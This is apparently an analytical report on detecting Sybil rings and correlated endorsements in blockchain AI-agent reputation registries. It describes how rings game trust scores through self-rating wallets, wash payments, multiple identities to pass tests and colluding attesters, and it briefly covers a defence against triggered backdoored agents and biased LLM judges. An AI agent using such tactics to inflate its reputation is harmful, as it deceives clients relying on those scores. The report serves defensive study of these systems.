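The 80 wallets got their money through a smart contract, and the rule for flagging reviewers excludes smart contracts as funders. The rule would therefore miss the study's clearest example of coordination unless something else linked the wallets. Xiong and colleagues found the wallets separately, by tracing contract payments back to the person or program that ordered each one. They were able to do this for 155 of 157 reviewers.

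*Detecting Sybil Addresses in Blockchain Airdrops* (2025) handles both exchanges and contracts differently. It uses a commercial database of address labels to exclude the addresses of exchanges and other institutions. But it keeps payments that a contract sends to many addresses at once, because this is a common way to fund Sybil identities, and the Base case supports that choice.

Xiong and colleagues do not mention excluding exchanges, or faucets, which give newcomers a little currency for their first fees. An exchange may pay thousands of unconnected customers from one wallet. Any two of those customers who became reviewers would be placed in the same group if their wallets received their first money from that exchange wallet.

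Such accidental matches are more likely when there are more reviewers. Suppose an exchange's wallet supplied the first funds of one reviewer in a thousand, and an honest reviewer is one of them. With $n$ reviewers on the blockchain, the chance that at least one other reviewer has the same funder is

$$1-0.999^{\,n-1}.$$

That is 7% for the 76 reviewers on BSC, 46% for the 618 on Ethereum and 95% for the 3,073 on Base. The actual proportions of flagged reviewers rise in the same order. The three proportions are therefore not comparable, although most of the flags may still be correct. A useful check would be to apply the same rule to random samples of ordinary wallets, equal in size to each group of reviewers. If it flagged 85% of ordinary wallets on Base, a rate of 90.6% among reviewers would be little evidence of common ownership.

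Platforms that register agents for customers could also cause false matches. Xiong and colleagues examined the 50 addresses on each blockchain that had received the most newly registered agents. An account associated with a platform called Nookplot had received 6,975 agents and passed 6,909 on to different addresses. Other platforms keep their customers' agents in a shared contract. The study does not show that any of these platforms also paid its customers' first fees, but a platform that did would appear to control every customer who later rated an agent.

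Automated reviews can also be honest. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* contains 980 feedback records from 197 addresses, and common tags include "liveness-check" and "oracle-screening". A company that checks daily whether thousands of agents are online would produce many similar ratings, perhaps from several wallets with one source of funds. Together, these ratings would represent only one opinion, but they could be accurate and independent of the agents' owners.

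A flag therefore means that a reviewer shares a source of funds with at least one other reviewer. It cannot show collusion between separate principals, and it is only partial evidence that one principal controls the wallets. The strength of the other evidence varies by blockchain. On BSC, a single group with highly repetitive behaviour wrote 77% of the flagged feedback, so most of it very probably came from one principal. On Ethereum, the group of nine wrote only about 7% of the flagged feedback. The researchers report that the largest groups generally reused scores and tags, but small groups could include many honest reviewers who happened to use the same exchange.

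More careful exclusions would not solve the problem completely, because an owner can choose where the money comes from. If analysts ignore exchanges, an owner can fund each new wallet with a separate withdrawal from an exchange, but if they include exchanges, they will also flag honest customers. The owner would still have to avoid other patterns, such as identical transaction histories or payments that return leftover money to one account.

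The study did not test whether the funder of a group of reviewers also owned or funded the agents that the group rated, so its flags do not reflect this link. The link would be much stronger evidence of self-rating than a funder shared by two reviewers. Xiong and colleagues do recommend extending the ban on self-rating from the owner's address to the owner's whole funding group. However, unless the registry left out exchanges, this would bar an honest customer who used the same exchange as the agent's owner.

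### The endorsement network on Ethereum

*Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* examines the endorsements themselves, using Ethereum data from the registry's launch to 9 June 2026. It describes the network as sparse and weakly clustered, with few ratings between agents, but does not give the number of these ratings.

The analysis also found that about 95% of the 34,338 agents had no client, and most of the rest had only one. This limits how many large cliques the network could contain, because each member of a clique needs a rating from every other member. Even a clique of three is possible only among agents with at least two clients each.

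| Size of clique | Clients each member needs | Agents with at least that many clients |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 179 |
| 4 | 3 | 104 |
| 5 | 4 | 44 |
| 6 | 5 | 35 |

At most 179 agents could therefore belong to cliques of three or more, and at most 35 to cliques of six or more. These counts do not rule out reciprocal pairs or one-way cycles, which require only one client per agent.

About 40% of all the agents belonged to owners with more than 250 each, though some of these owners may have been platforms. Most of these agents showed no visible activity. The analysis classes as inactive about 98% of the agents that owners registered in batches, compared with 94% of the rest. Owning many identities was therefore much more common than using them to build a reputation.

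The way the registry records ratings may partly explain why so few appear between agents. If the owners of agents X and Y agree to praise each other's agents, and each uses a fresh wallet to do it, the registry will show one unknown wallet rating X and another rating Y, with no cycle. An analyst could recover the reciprocal pair only by using funding records to connect each wallet to its owner. A search for cycles among registered agents would miss the arrangement even if it were common.

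A commenter on the analysis pointed out that some dealings between agents may also leave no record on Ethereum. Its author agreed that high fees probably keep activity off Ethereum and noted that Base has much more feedback. In *The Web4 Agent Economy*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) counted 527,270 feedback records across 26 blockchains on 3 August 2026. Of these, 79% were on Base and 0.6% on Ethereum. The sparse network on Ethereum is therefore a poor guide to the registry as a whole.

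The count for Base, 418,959, is also more than three times what Xiong and colleagues had found by mid-May, so their results describe an early period. The growth is uncertain, however, because the two studies seem to count differently. Nobody can delete feedback from the ledger, yet Jin and colleagues report 11,705 records on BSC, far fewer than the 29,444 in the earlier study.

Of the ring shapes defined earlier, only the star is well documented in the registry. The nine reviewers on Ethereum formed three overlapping stars, one around each agent they rated. The groups on BSC and Base also sent ratings outwards from wallets with a common source of funds. These stars were self-attestation rings if the owners of the rated agents controlled or paid for the wallets, but whether they did is unknown. Neither study measured how often owners rate their own agents through a second wallet or documented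 a reciprocal pair, a longer cycle, a clique or a layered ring among registered agents.

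## Endorsers that share a model or a source of evidence

Funding records can link wallets that belong to one owner, but they cannot show whether agents with different owners will make the same mistakes. If A, B and C all run on the same language model and it misreads a clause in X's translation, all three may approve the work. Their honest endorsements would then give a customer little more evidence than one would. The same can happen if the agents run on different models but all rely on the same flawed test report.

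### The effective number of endorsers

A formula from survey statistics converts correlated opinions into an equivalent number of independent ones. Suppose $n$ endorsers rate an agent, each rating contains an error with variance $v$, and the errors of any two endorsers have correlation $r$. The error of the average rating then has variance

$$\frac{v}{n}\left[1+(n-1)r\right].$$

The average of $m$ independent ratings would have an error variance of $v/m$. Setting the two equal and solving for $m$ gives the effective number of endorsers:

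$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

Five endorsers with a correlation of $r = 0.6$ count as $5/3.4$, or about 1.5, independent endorsers. Adding more hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed $1/r$, which is about 1.67 here.

The formula assumes that every pair has the same correlation and that every rating gets the same weight. Suppose four of the five endorsers run on one model and always err together, while the fifth is independent. Six of the ten pairs have a correlation of 1 and four have a correlation of 0, so the average is 0.6 and the formula again gives about 1.5 independent opinions. But an observer who knows which four are copies can count them as one, which leaves two independent opinions. If each endorser approves 90% of good agents and 20% of bad ones, as in the earlier example, five independent approvals would multiply the odds that an agent is good by $4.5^5$,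 or about 1,845. With four copies among the five, the correct multiplier is $4.5^2$, or about 20.

The correlation has to be between the endorsers' errors, not their verdicts, because two excellent endorsers will almost always agree in approving good agents and rejecting bad ones. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) therefore calculates the correlation separately for correct and incorrect items, since pooling them makes accurate judges look dependent. The formula also does not account for any error that is the same for every agent. If all five endorsers overrate every agent by ten points, their average is ten points too high whatever the value of $r$.

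*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) separates the effect of a shared source from that of a shared model. Suppose several agents read the same report, which is wrong by an amount with variance $\sigma^2$, and each agent misreads it by a further amount with variance $\nu^2$. If their misreadings have correlation $\gamma$, the correlation between their total errors is

$$r=\frac{\sigma^2+\gamma\nu^2}{\sigma^2+\nu^2}.$$

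With $\sigma^2=\nu^2=1$ and $\gamma=0.2$, $r$ is 0.6. Switching to models whose misreadings are unrelated lowers $r$ to 0.5, and five endorsers then count as 1.7 independent ones. Keeping the same model but giving each agent its own equally good report lowers $r$ to 0.1, and the five count as 3.6. With these numbers, sharing a source reduces the effective number of endorsers much more than sharing a model does.

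### How often language models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, by 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

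Two models can agree more often than chance without having anything in common, because one wrong option may mislead everybody. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) therefore compares models with people. Nine models from seven companies judged how pairs of sentences were related, on items that 100 people had also labelled. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine counted as about 2.2 independent judges. On two similar datasets they counted as 2.4 and 2.5. Ten human labels drawn at random counted as between 4.0 and 5.8. The human labels counted as fewer than ten because some items mislead many people, but the models fell much further short of their full number.

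Unanimous approval was weak evidence. All nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items in the main test and were wrong on 9.1% of those. Kohli calculates that the error rate would have been about 0.02% if the models' errors had been independent.

A larger panel barely helped. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) found that 32 models counted as 2.0 to 2.2 judges. Their study used the same three collections of items as Kohli, so the two studies are not fully independent. Li and colleagues also show that the effective number depends on what the panel is meant to estimate. The same panels were worth 2.3 to 3.8 human labels when the aim was to reproduce the proportion of people who chose each label.

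It is less clear how much an observer gains by choosing endorsers built on different companies' models. In Kohli's panel, pairs of models from the same company had a correlation of about 0.44, barely above the 0.39 for other pairs, and the most similar pair was an Anthropic model and a Google model. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product data and found a larger gap, with correlations of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them. Replacing copies of one model with different models is more clearly worthwhile. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on estimating quantities and found correlations of 0.73 to 0.91 between answers from the same model and 0.37 to 0.60 between answers from different models.

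A panel with a low effective number can still be useful. The 21 judges in SynthAVE had an effective number of only 2.6, but together they outperformed every individual judge. In other tests, one good judge did better than the panel. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the vote did not show which one. An observer needs questions with known answers to find out which judge is best before relying on it.

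In all these tests, every judge saw the same items. Agents that bought different translations from X would share a model but judge different texts, so their errors would probably be less correlated than the judges' errors were. The figures apply more directly to agents that all review the same piece of work.

### Endorsers that resemble the agent they endorse

The effective number measures similarity among the endorsers. An endorser may also resemble the agent it is rating, which can raise the rating itself. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this with a score called CAPA:

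$$\kappa_p=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often two models agree, taking into account the probability each gives to every answer, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree. A score of 0 means no more agreement than accuracy alone would produce.

Nine models then judged, without an answer key, whether other models' answers to difficult questions were correct. They gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains part of the correlation, because a model that resembles a good judge is likely to be good. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65. One large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model was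 more accurate (51% against 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions).

A judge model that would give a wrong answer itself will mark that answer as correct when another model gives it. This is probably why Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

Endorsers that share a model or a source of evidence are more likely to make a mistake like C's together. If each honest agent approves 20% of bad agents, three that judge independently will all approve the same bad agent 0.8% of the time, while three that share one judgment will do so 20% of the time. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) measured the effect in teams whose members had to interpret a teammate's behaviour. Three copies of the same Claude model were all wrong together 4.7 to 18.6 times as often as they would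 be if their errors were independent. Methods such as maximum flow and SybilRank rely on honest agents making few mistaken endorsements, but an adversary that finds one error in a popular model may collect many of them.

### Do language-model agents praise too readily?

An honest endorser that approves almost every agent is nearly as uninformative as a ring member that approves the rest of its ring.

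Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, reported that language-model agents prefer positive gossip. Their system, RepuNet, lets each agent keep a written opinion and a score for every peer it knows, pass on gossip, and drop partners with bad reputations. Twenty agents used it in three scenarios. In the scenario where agents chose whether to join a voluntary energy-saving programme, about 90% of the gossip was positive.

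But about 85% of the agents were taking part by the end, so most of the praise may have been deserved. The researchers measured the gossip with a program that rates a text's tone but not its accuracy. Many of the agents were also told to put the community first, and *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) criticises RepuNet for depending on such agents. The experiment therefore does not establish that agents vouch too readily. A better test would count how often they praise partners that treated them badly.

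Gossip also had little effect on behaviour in RepuNet. Removing gossip lowered cooperation by 2 to 4 percentage points, whereas removing reputations lowered it by 47 to 72. Agents that had met a partner could rely on their own experience instead of gossip.

### Circular evidence

A RepuNet listener records who passed on a piece of gossip, but not where that agent learned it. This matters once agents repeat what they have heard. Suppose C tells A that X is reliable, and A, which has never dealt with X, endorses X on C's word. C later finds A's endorsement and treats it as confirmation. C has now counted its own opinion twice, which raises the multiplier on the odds from 4.5 to about 20 although nobody has examined X again. The registry shows two endorsements from separate owners but not the loop between them, because it doesn't record what the agents read.

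Engineers who combine readings from several sensors call this double counting. Suppose two radar stations independently estimate an aircraft's position, each with an error variance of 4. Station 1 sends its estimate to station 2, which averages the two and returns a result with a variance of 2. If station 1 treats this result as independent of its original estimate and combines them, it calculates a variance of 1.33. But its own reading now has twice the weight of the other station's, so the true variance is 2.22, which is higher than both the calculated figure and the variance of the result station 2 returned.

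If station 1 had a record of what it sent, it could subtract its own contribution from the reply. Otherwise, it can use covariance intersection, a rule for combining estimates whose correlation is unknown. For a single quantity, this means keeping the more precise estimate, here the one with a variance of 2. An observer of agents could similarly accept only the strongest chain of endorsements, but would then lose any real confirmation the others provide.

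Subjective logic, developed by Audun Jøsang, who also co-designed the Beta score, handles the problem through the structure of the graph. An opinion in this system consists of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. After $r$ good and $s$ bad reports, they are

$$b=\frac{r}{r+s+2},\qquad d=\frac{s}{r+s+2},\qquad u=\frac{2}{r+s+2}.$$

If C has eight good reports about X, its belief is 0.8 and its uncertainty is 0.2. An observer combines opinions that rest on separate evidence by adding up the reports behind them. Suppose A and B both repeat C's opinion to S, which trusts them completely. If S adds up the reports, it counts sixteen and its belief rises to 0.89, although only eight reports exist.

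Subjective logic therefore requires independent paths, so that no endorsement is counted twice. The example network violates this condition because trust can travel from S to C through A, through B, or through A and then B. An observer can merge these routes at C and use C's endorsement of X once, but S's endorsement of A and B's endorsement of C would still each be counted twice. Jøsang's original remedy is to drop an endorsement, such as A's endorsement of B, so that the remaining routes do not overlap, but this discards some genuine evidence. A later variant keeps every endorsement and divides the weight of each shared one between the routes that use it.

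### NostrAgent and the cost of overlapping paths

Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *NostrAgent*, propose an identity system in which agents publish signed endorsements, each with a confidence $w$ between 0 and 1. An observer calculates trust from all the paths that start at its seeds:

$$\text{trust}=1-\prod_{p}\left(1-d^{\,|p|}\prod_{i\in p}w_i\right),$$

where $|p|$ is the number of endorsements on path $p$. By default, $d$ is 0.5 and paths may have at most four endorsements. The rule treats every path as independent evidence.

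With all confidences at 1, three paths lead from S to X after C's mistake. Two have three endorsements and are worth 0.125 each, and the third has four and is worth 0.0625. The result is

$$1-0.875\times0.875\times0.9375\approx0.28,$$

more than twice the value of the best single path, even though all three rest on C's one endorsement. X still ranks below A, B and C, which score between 0.51 and 0.63.

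Part of the increase is justified, because S has more than one reason to trust C. If each endorsement has an independent 50% chance of being sound, the chance that at least one sound route connects S to X is 0.23. The rule therefore overstates X's trust by about a fifth.

Larsen and Moghaddam acknowledge that their rule counts a shared link once for every path that uses it. They calculate that when two paths of two endorsements each share one endorsement, the rule overstates trust by at most 1/16. But the error grows with the number of paths. In the next table, S endorses several agents, all of them endorse C, and C endorses X.

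| Agents between S and C | Best single path | Shared link counted once | NostrAgent's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.125 | 0.381 | 0.487 |
| 10 | 0.125 | 0.472 | 0.737 |
| 20 | 0.125 | 0.498 | 0.931 |

C's endorsement is worth only 0.5, so X should never score more than that, however well S knows C.

A ring can create overlapping paths. Suppose A, rather than C, had endorsed X by mistake, and X then endorsed 50 fake identities that all endorsed Y. Each would add a path of four endorsements, and Y would score about 0.97, even though all 50 paths depend on A's endorsement of X. In Larsen and Moghaddam's test, a ring of 20 identities reached 0.998. Larsen and Moghaddam rely on a charge for each identity to deter such attacks, but five identities reached 0.48 for 5,000 satoshis (a satoshi is a hundred-millionth of a bitcoin).

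Maximum flow avoids this inflation because a shared link can carry no more than its own capacity. A program could also treat trust as a probability, as NostrAgent does, and estimate it by simulation. In each run, it would delete each endorsement with a probability of one half, then count how often a route survives across runs. Two agents on separate routes may still rely on the same evidence, such as a report both have read, and neither method would detect this.

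### Trust based on audited behaviour

An operator that can watch its team of agents at work does not need their endorsements. *DynaTrust* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence for such teams against agents that behave well until a trigger makes them harmful. The edges in its graph are the channels agents may use to communicate, and each agent has a trust score. A program audits the instructions that agents send each other and updates the sender's score with a version of the Beta formula that gives unsafe instructions much more weight than safe ones. If an agent's score falls below about 0.3, the system disconnects it and starts a replacement with an empty memory.

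Agents in this system cannot raise each other's trust by exchanging praise, but the audit can still rely on agents that are not independent. A jury of trusted agents votes on doubtful instructions, and the system weights each vote by the juror's trust and confidence. It does not adjust the weights for correlation between jurors, so five jurors on the same model would count as five separate opinions. If an agent's original fault lay in its model and not in its memory, a replacement on the same model would also have that fault.

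### Records that would reveal dependence

To draw a dependency graph, an analyst would need to know where each endorsement came from. A useful record would include the job the endorser based its opinion on, or a note that the endorser had not dealt with the agent directly. It would also list the reports and other endorsements the endorser relied on, its model and version, and any outside data service it used. A program could then follow these links back to the original observations. In the circular example, A's endorsement would lead to C's, and C's to a single job, so S would count one observation instead of two. ERC-8004 lets clients attach a file to their feedback, so they could publish such records without changing the registry.

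However, the endorser would supply most of this information itself. An outsider may be able to confirm a job that left a payment on the ledger, but not what an agent read or which model it ran. A ring would leave out its common sources, so an admission of dependence is more credible than a claim of independence. A cautious observer could treat all endorsements without records as one opinion, though this would also penalise honest agents that keep their customers' business confidential.

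Endorsers that accurately report different model names can still make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues found two models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, that gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, and knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. An observer can look for this similarity by giving endorsers the same jobs with known results and comparing their mistakes, but good endorsers make few mistakes to compare. Kohli's estimate became stable after about 200 items, using models that were wrong about a third of the time. An observer would need more than 3,000 jobs to collect as many mistakes from endorsers that err on 2% of jobs.

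## What an endorsement is backed by: payments, tests and signatures

An endorser that claims to have rated an agent after a real job may have invented the job. Signatures, payments, test results and stakes can support such a claim, but each proves only a narrower fact, not that the endorsement is honest.

| Backing | What it proves | What it costs a ring |
|---|---|---|
| One signature | The holder of a key made the statement | Nothing |
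| Two signatures | The holders of two keys agreed | Nothing if one owner holds both |
| Payment to a ring member | Money moved between two wallets | At most the fee |
| Payment to an outsider | Money moved between two wallets | The price and the fee, less the value of the service |
| Repeatable test | The agent passed that test at that time | Enough ability, or enough attempts, to pass |
| Stake | The owner will lose money if someone establishes a fault | The use of the money while it is locked up, plus any losses |

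A signature prevents anyone without C's private key from forging C's endorsement. If both parties must sign the record of a job, X also can't invent a job for C. But the owner of X, Y and Z has all three keys, so it can sign for both parties in any job between them.

*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that an agent's identity should include its operator and its model or software version, as well as a name or wallet. A signature on such a description would make it harder for the owner to deny later, but the description could still be false.

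### Payments that return to the payer

*How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou et al., 2026) examined 136.7 million x402 payments on Base, worth $44.1 million, from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026. The ledger does not show whether anyone delivered a service, so the researchers checked whether the money reached someone outside the payer's group of wallets. They grouped wallets that shared a funder or had addresses with the same unusual ending.

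| Type of payment | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious: a wallet paid itself, or no money left the group | 21.2% | 54.1% |
| Internal: payer and recipient were in one group, but some money left it | 63.8% | 16.8% |
| Unattributed: no known link between payer and recipient | 15.0% | 29.1% |

Three wallets made 27.1 million payments to themselves in November 2025, then stopped within two seconds of each other. In another case, 337 wallets with a common funder made 31.6 million payments to one recipient. The recipient collected $415,765 and returned 98.3% of it to the funder, so the net cost was $6,917, or about $0.0002 a payment.

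These payments cost so little because companies called facilitators submit x402 payments to the blockchain and pay the transaction fees. Ling and colleagues estimate the fees for all 136.7 million payments at about $356,000, or a quarter of a cent each, which is less than a sixth of the fee in Anduin's cost model. Payers have a reason to exploit this, since some public indexes rank services by their number of payments. The largest sustained fall in daily payments began on 1 January 2026, when the main facilitator introduced a charge. But several large groups of wallets wound down that month, so the charge may not have caused all of the fall.

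Internal payments may be genuine, because the shared funder could be a platform that manages its customers' wallets. But a ring's payments could be classed as unattributed if it funds each wallet separately. Ling and colleagues therefore give only a range for genuine trade. The lower bound is the $187,861 that reached advertised services with no known link to the payer, and the upper bound is the $20.3 million that could not be proved fictitious.

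Artemis, a blockchain analytics company, classed an average of 64% of x402 transactions as manipulated over the 91 days to 7 February 2026, according to Four Pillars' *x402 on Polygon*. Artemis keeps its full detection rules secret to stop projects from evading them, so outsiders cannot check the figure.

The time of day when a wallet is active is another clue to whether its payments are genuine. Ling and colleagues measured how much each wallet's activity varied over the day, on a scale where 0 means equal activity around the clock. The median was 0.79 for wallets that paid advertised services and 0.08 for those that made fictitious payments. But an honest monitoring agent may also work all night, and a ring's owner can easily program its wallets to pause for part of each day.

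### Evidence attached to ERC-8004 feedback

A client that rates an agent under ERC-8004 can attach a file that refers to a payment or a task. The registry does not require or check this evidence. Xiong and colleagues counted how many ratings included such evidence, and how many of those ratings came from reviewers they had flagged for sharing a first funder.

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
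| Ratings with a payment proof | 2 | 0 | 770 |
| Ratings with only a task link | 38 | 0 | 43 |
| Share of ratings with neither | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Flagged, of ratings with a payment proof | 100% | none to check | 92.6% |
| Flagged, of ratings with a task link | 100% | none to check | 100% |
| Flagged, of ratings with neither | 40.6% | 96.3% | 92.6% |

On Base, ratings with a payment proof were flagged almost exactly as often as ratings without evidence, so a client could not avoid flagged reviewers by accepting only ratings with a proof. The proofs may still be genuine, since a shared funder may be an exchange and a flagged reviewer may have paid for a real job.

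An unchecked proof of payment is no evidence that a rating is honest, because anyone can copy a payment reference from the public ledger. If half of honest clients attach a reference to their ratings, a ring can attach one to half of its ratings too. The proof then multiplies the odds that a rating is honest by $0.5/0.5 = 1$.

To check a proof, a program would have to find the payment on the ledger and confirm that it came before the rating. It would also have to confirm that the payer was the reviewer, the recipient was the rated agent, and nobody had already used the payment to support another rating. Matching the recipient to the rated agent is difficult because several agents may share a wallet.

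Escrow can also hide who earned a payment. On Base, 669 ratings carried an x402 reference number, and 668 of these pointed to payments into a single account belonging to the Agent Commerce Protocol, a system that holds a client's money until the provider finishes the job. The deposits did not include a job number, and the addresses that later received money from escrow did not match any wallet declared by a registered agent. The payments were real, but an outsider could not tell whether the rated agents had earned them. A job number on each deposit and a declared payout address for each agent would make this much easier to check.

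Xiong and colleagues also looked for reviewers who had paid but attached no proof. During the study period, only 6.2% of reviewers on Base made the kind of stablecoin transfer that x402 uses, and they wrote 5.1% of the feedback. The researchers treat the rest of the feedback as unsupported by any x402 payment, though some of it could have come from real customers who paid from another wallet or used a free service.

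Requiring a payment for each rating deters slander more than self-praise, even if every payment is fully checked. Suppose the registry accepted only ratings backed by a payment of at least $5. To slander A, X's owner would have to pay A $5 for each bad rating, although the owner would get some work in return. To praise X, the owner could pay X from a second wallet and keep the $5, so self-praise would be almost free unless the program also traced the money after X received it.

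Xiong and colleagues recommend that the registry require verifiable evidence for every rating. If that is impractical at first, they suggest that the registry's summary at least count ratings with and without evidence separately. Those counts would help only if the registry checked the evidence, since a ring could otherwise fill in the missing references.

### An attester as a notary

Signatures and payments reveal little about the quality of an agent's work, but a test can measure it. Mittal (2026) uses an economic argument in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* to explain why agent markets need tests. If buyers cannot tell good sellers from bad ones, they offer everyone an average price. Good sellers then have little reason to spend money on quality, and quality across the market falls. An agent's listing typically names a skill but not how often the agent performs it correctly,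 so reliable and unreliable agents can publish the same listing.

A client can test an agent with a task whose answer the client already knows. Repeating such tests for every client is wasteful, so an independent attester could test the agent once and sign the result. Clients would then have to trust the attester, which might be careless or corrupt.

Mittal argues that an attester should act as a notary, recording how an agent was tested rather than certifying that the agent is good. It should name a public test, give the random seed it used and publish a signed transcript. These records would go into a public log that allows additions but no deletions. Anyone could then repeat the test and expose an attester that had made up its results. The proposal is modelled on Certificate Transparency, whose public logs expose improperly issued web certificates. Clients could also compare an attester's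 results with their own experience, and a client that trusted no attester could still run its own tests.

Mittal also works out when tests can separate good agents from bad ones. Let $g$ be what an agent gains if clients believe it is good, $c_H$ the cost of passing for a good agent, and $c_H+c$ the cost for a bad one. Good agents take the test and bad ones do not if

$$c_H \le g < c_H + c.$$

Extra identities can make this condition harder to meet. Suppose an agent has to get at least eight of ten tasks right. An agent that is right 92% of the time passes 96% of such tests, while one that is right 55% of the time passes 10%. A single pass multiplies the odds that an agent is the better of the two by about 9.6. But the owner of the weaker agent could register it under ten names, test each one and advertise only a name that passed. At least one would pass 65% of the time. The log would show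 the failures, but under names the owner had abandoned.

If each attempt costs $10, the bad agent's owner will spend about $100 on average to pass, compared with about $10 for a good agent's owner. Under Mittal's condition, the test separates good agents from bad ones only if a good reputation is worth between roughly $10 and $100. A longer test or a higher fee would raise the upper limit, but also the cost for honest newcomers.

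Mittal concedes that a provider and an attester can profit from collusion until clients have seen enough bad results to notice. Repeating tests costs money, and a public log exposes invented results but not a biased choice of test. For example, an attester could help a weak translator by testing it only on simple contracts, and every repetition would confirm the result. Mittal also accepts that some abilities are hard to test repeatably, in which case clients have to trust the attester's word.

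Public tests have a related weakness, because an owner can prepare an agent for the questions. Secret questions prevent this, but then outsiders cannot repeat the test. An owner can also replace the underlying model after the agent has passed. Mittal proposes that results expire after a set time or when the model changes, but an owner who wants to cheat will not announce the change.

The paper reports no tests of real agents. In its simulation, bad agents stop overclaiming once it costs them more than they gain, which follows from the assumptions. How large $g$ and $c$ are in a real market remains unknown.

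### Stakes and validators

A stake is a deposit that its owner loses if someone establishes a fault. If cheating would gain X's owner $G$ and the chance that anyone proves it is $p$, a stake $S$ deters cheating only if

$$pS > G.$$

For a gain of $50 and a 20% chance of proof, the stake would have to exceed $250. The same stake deters missed deadlines much better than bad translations, because missed deadlines are easier to prove. If ring members decide the disputes, the chance of proof is zero and no stake is large enough.

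Mittal suggests that attesters post a bond, which would go to a harmed client if an audit found inflated results. A dishonest attester might recover its bond by using a second wallet to pose as the harmed client. Destroying part of every forfeited bond would prevent the attester from recovering all of it, but would leave less compensation for real victims.

Reviewers under ERC-8004 do not have to stake anything. For the standard's planned Validation Registry, De Rossi and colleagues give the example of validators that put up a stake and rerun a job. Rerunning works well for a calculation with one correct answer, but two honest translators will produce different texts, so a mismatch does not prove a fault. The registry could also record cryptographic proofs that a particular model produced a particular output, but such a proof can be valid even if the output is a bad translation.

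There is little evidence yet of how these checks perform. Xiong and colleagues found no working Validation Registry on three blockchains, and Quicknode (2026) listed it as pending on a fourth, Mantle, in late April, although versions existed on test networks. Quicknode's *Indexer status* page also showed identity and reputation registries on the Abstract blockchain but no validation registry. Results from a test network would provide little evidence about stakes, because the money there has no value.

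A validator's score will need the same scrutiny as any other endorsement. Quicknode warns that nobody can audit the basis for a "safety" score unless the request defines the test, and that a validator may give every agent between 95 and 100. Ethereum's *ERC-8126*, a proposed standard for companies that verify agents, includes cryptographic proof that a check took place without revealing the underlying data. This would protect an agent's confidential information, but Mittal's notary model requires that outsiders be able to repeat the check, which they could not do without the data.

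## Acting on a suspected ring: false accusations, framing and distrust

Even a good detector can be wrong about most of the agents it flags. Suppose a marketplace has 10,000 agents, and 1% of them belong to rings. Its detector catches 90% of ring members and wrongly flags 5% of the other agents. The proportion of flagged agents that belong to a ring is then

$$\frac{0.9\times100}{0.9\times100+0.05\times9{,}900}=\frac{90}{585}\approx15\%.$$

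The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how common rings are. If 20% of the agents belonged to rings, 82% of the flags would be correct. A marketplace seldom knows what share of its agents belong to rings, since it needs a detector to find out.

A second check on the 585 flagged agents, such as tracing their funding, could help. If it had the same error rates as the first check and its mistakes were unrelated, it would leave 81 ring members and about 25 honest agents flagged, so 77% of the remaining flags would be correct. But members of an honest group that joined through one platform might both endorse each other and share a funder, and then both checks would wrongly flag them.

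Excluding all 585 agents makes sense only if leaving a ring member in place does more than $495/90 = 5.5$ times as much harm as excluding an honest agent. Milder responses harm honest agents less, so weaker evidence can justify them.

### What each response does to guilty and innocent groups

The table shows how many endorsements the agents in the example network would keep after C's mistake. One column is for the case where the detector rightly flags X, Y and Z, and the other is for the case where it wrongly flags A, B and C.

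| Response | X, Y, Z (rightly flagged) | A, B, C (wrongly flagged) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Ignore endorsements inside the group | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| Count the group as one endorser | 2, 1, 1 | 2, 2, 1 |
| Halve the members' totals | 1.5, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Exclude the members | Not listed | Not listed |

Ignoring endorsements inside the group is an appropriate response to what the detector has found, and the client then relies on what outsiders say. X still has C's endorsement, while Y and Z become unknown. A false flag harms C because it has no endorser outside its own group.

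If the marketplace counts the group as one endorser, C keeps one endorsement, but so do Y and Z, whose only support is each other. Counting the group as one works better for judging agents outside it. If X, Y and Z all endorsed a fourth agent, their endorsements would count as one. Xiong and colleagues propose a cap per principal that works this way, but they leave its effect on new agents to future research.

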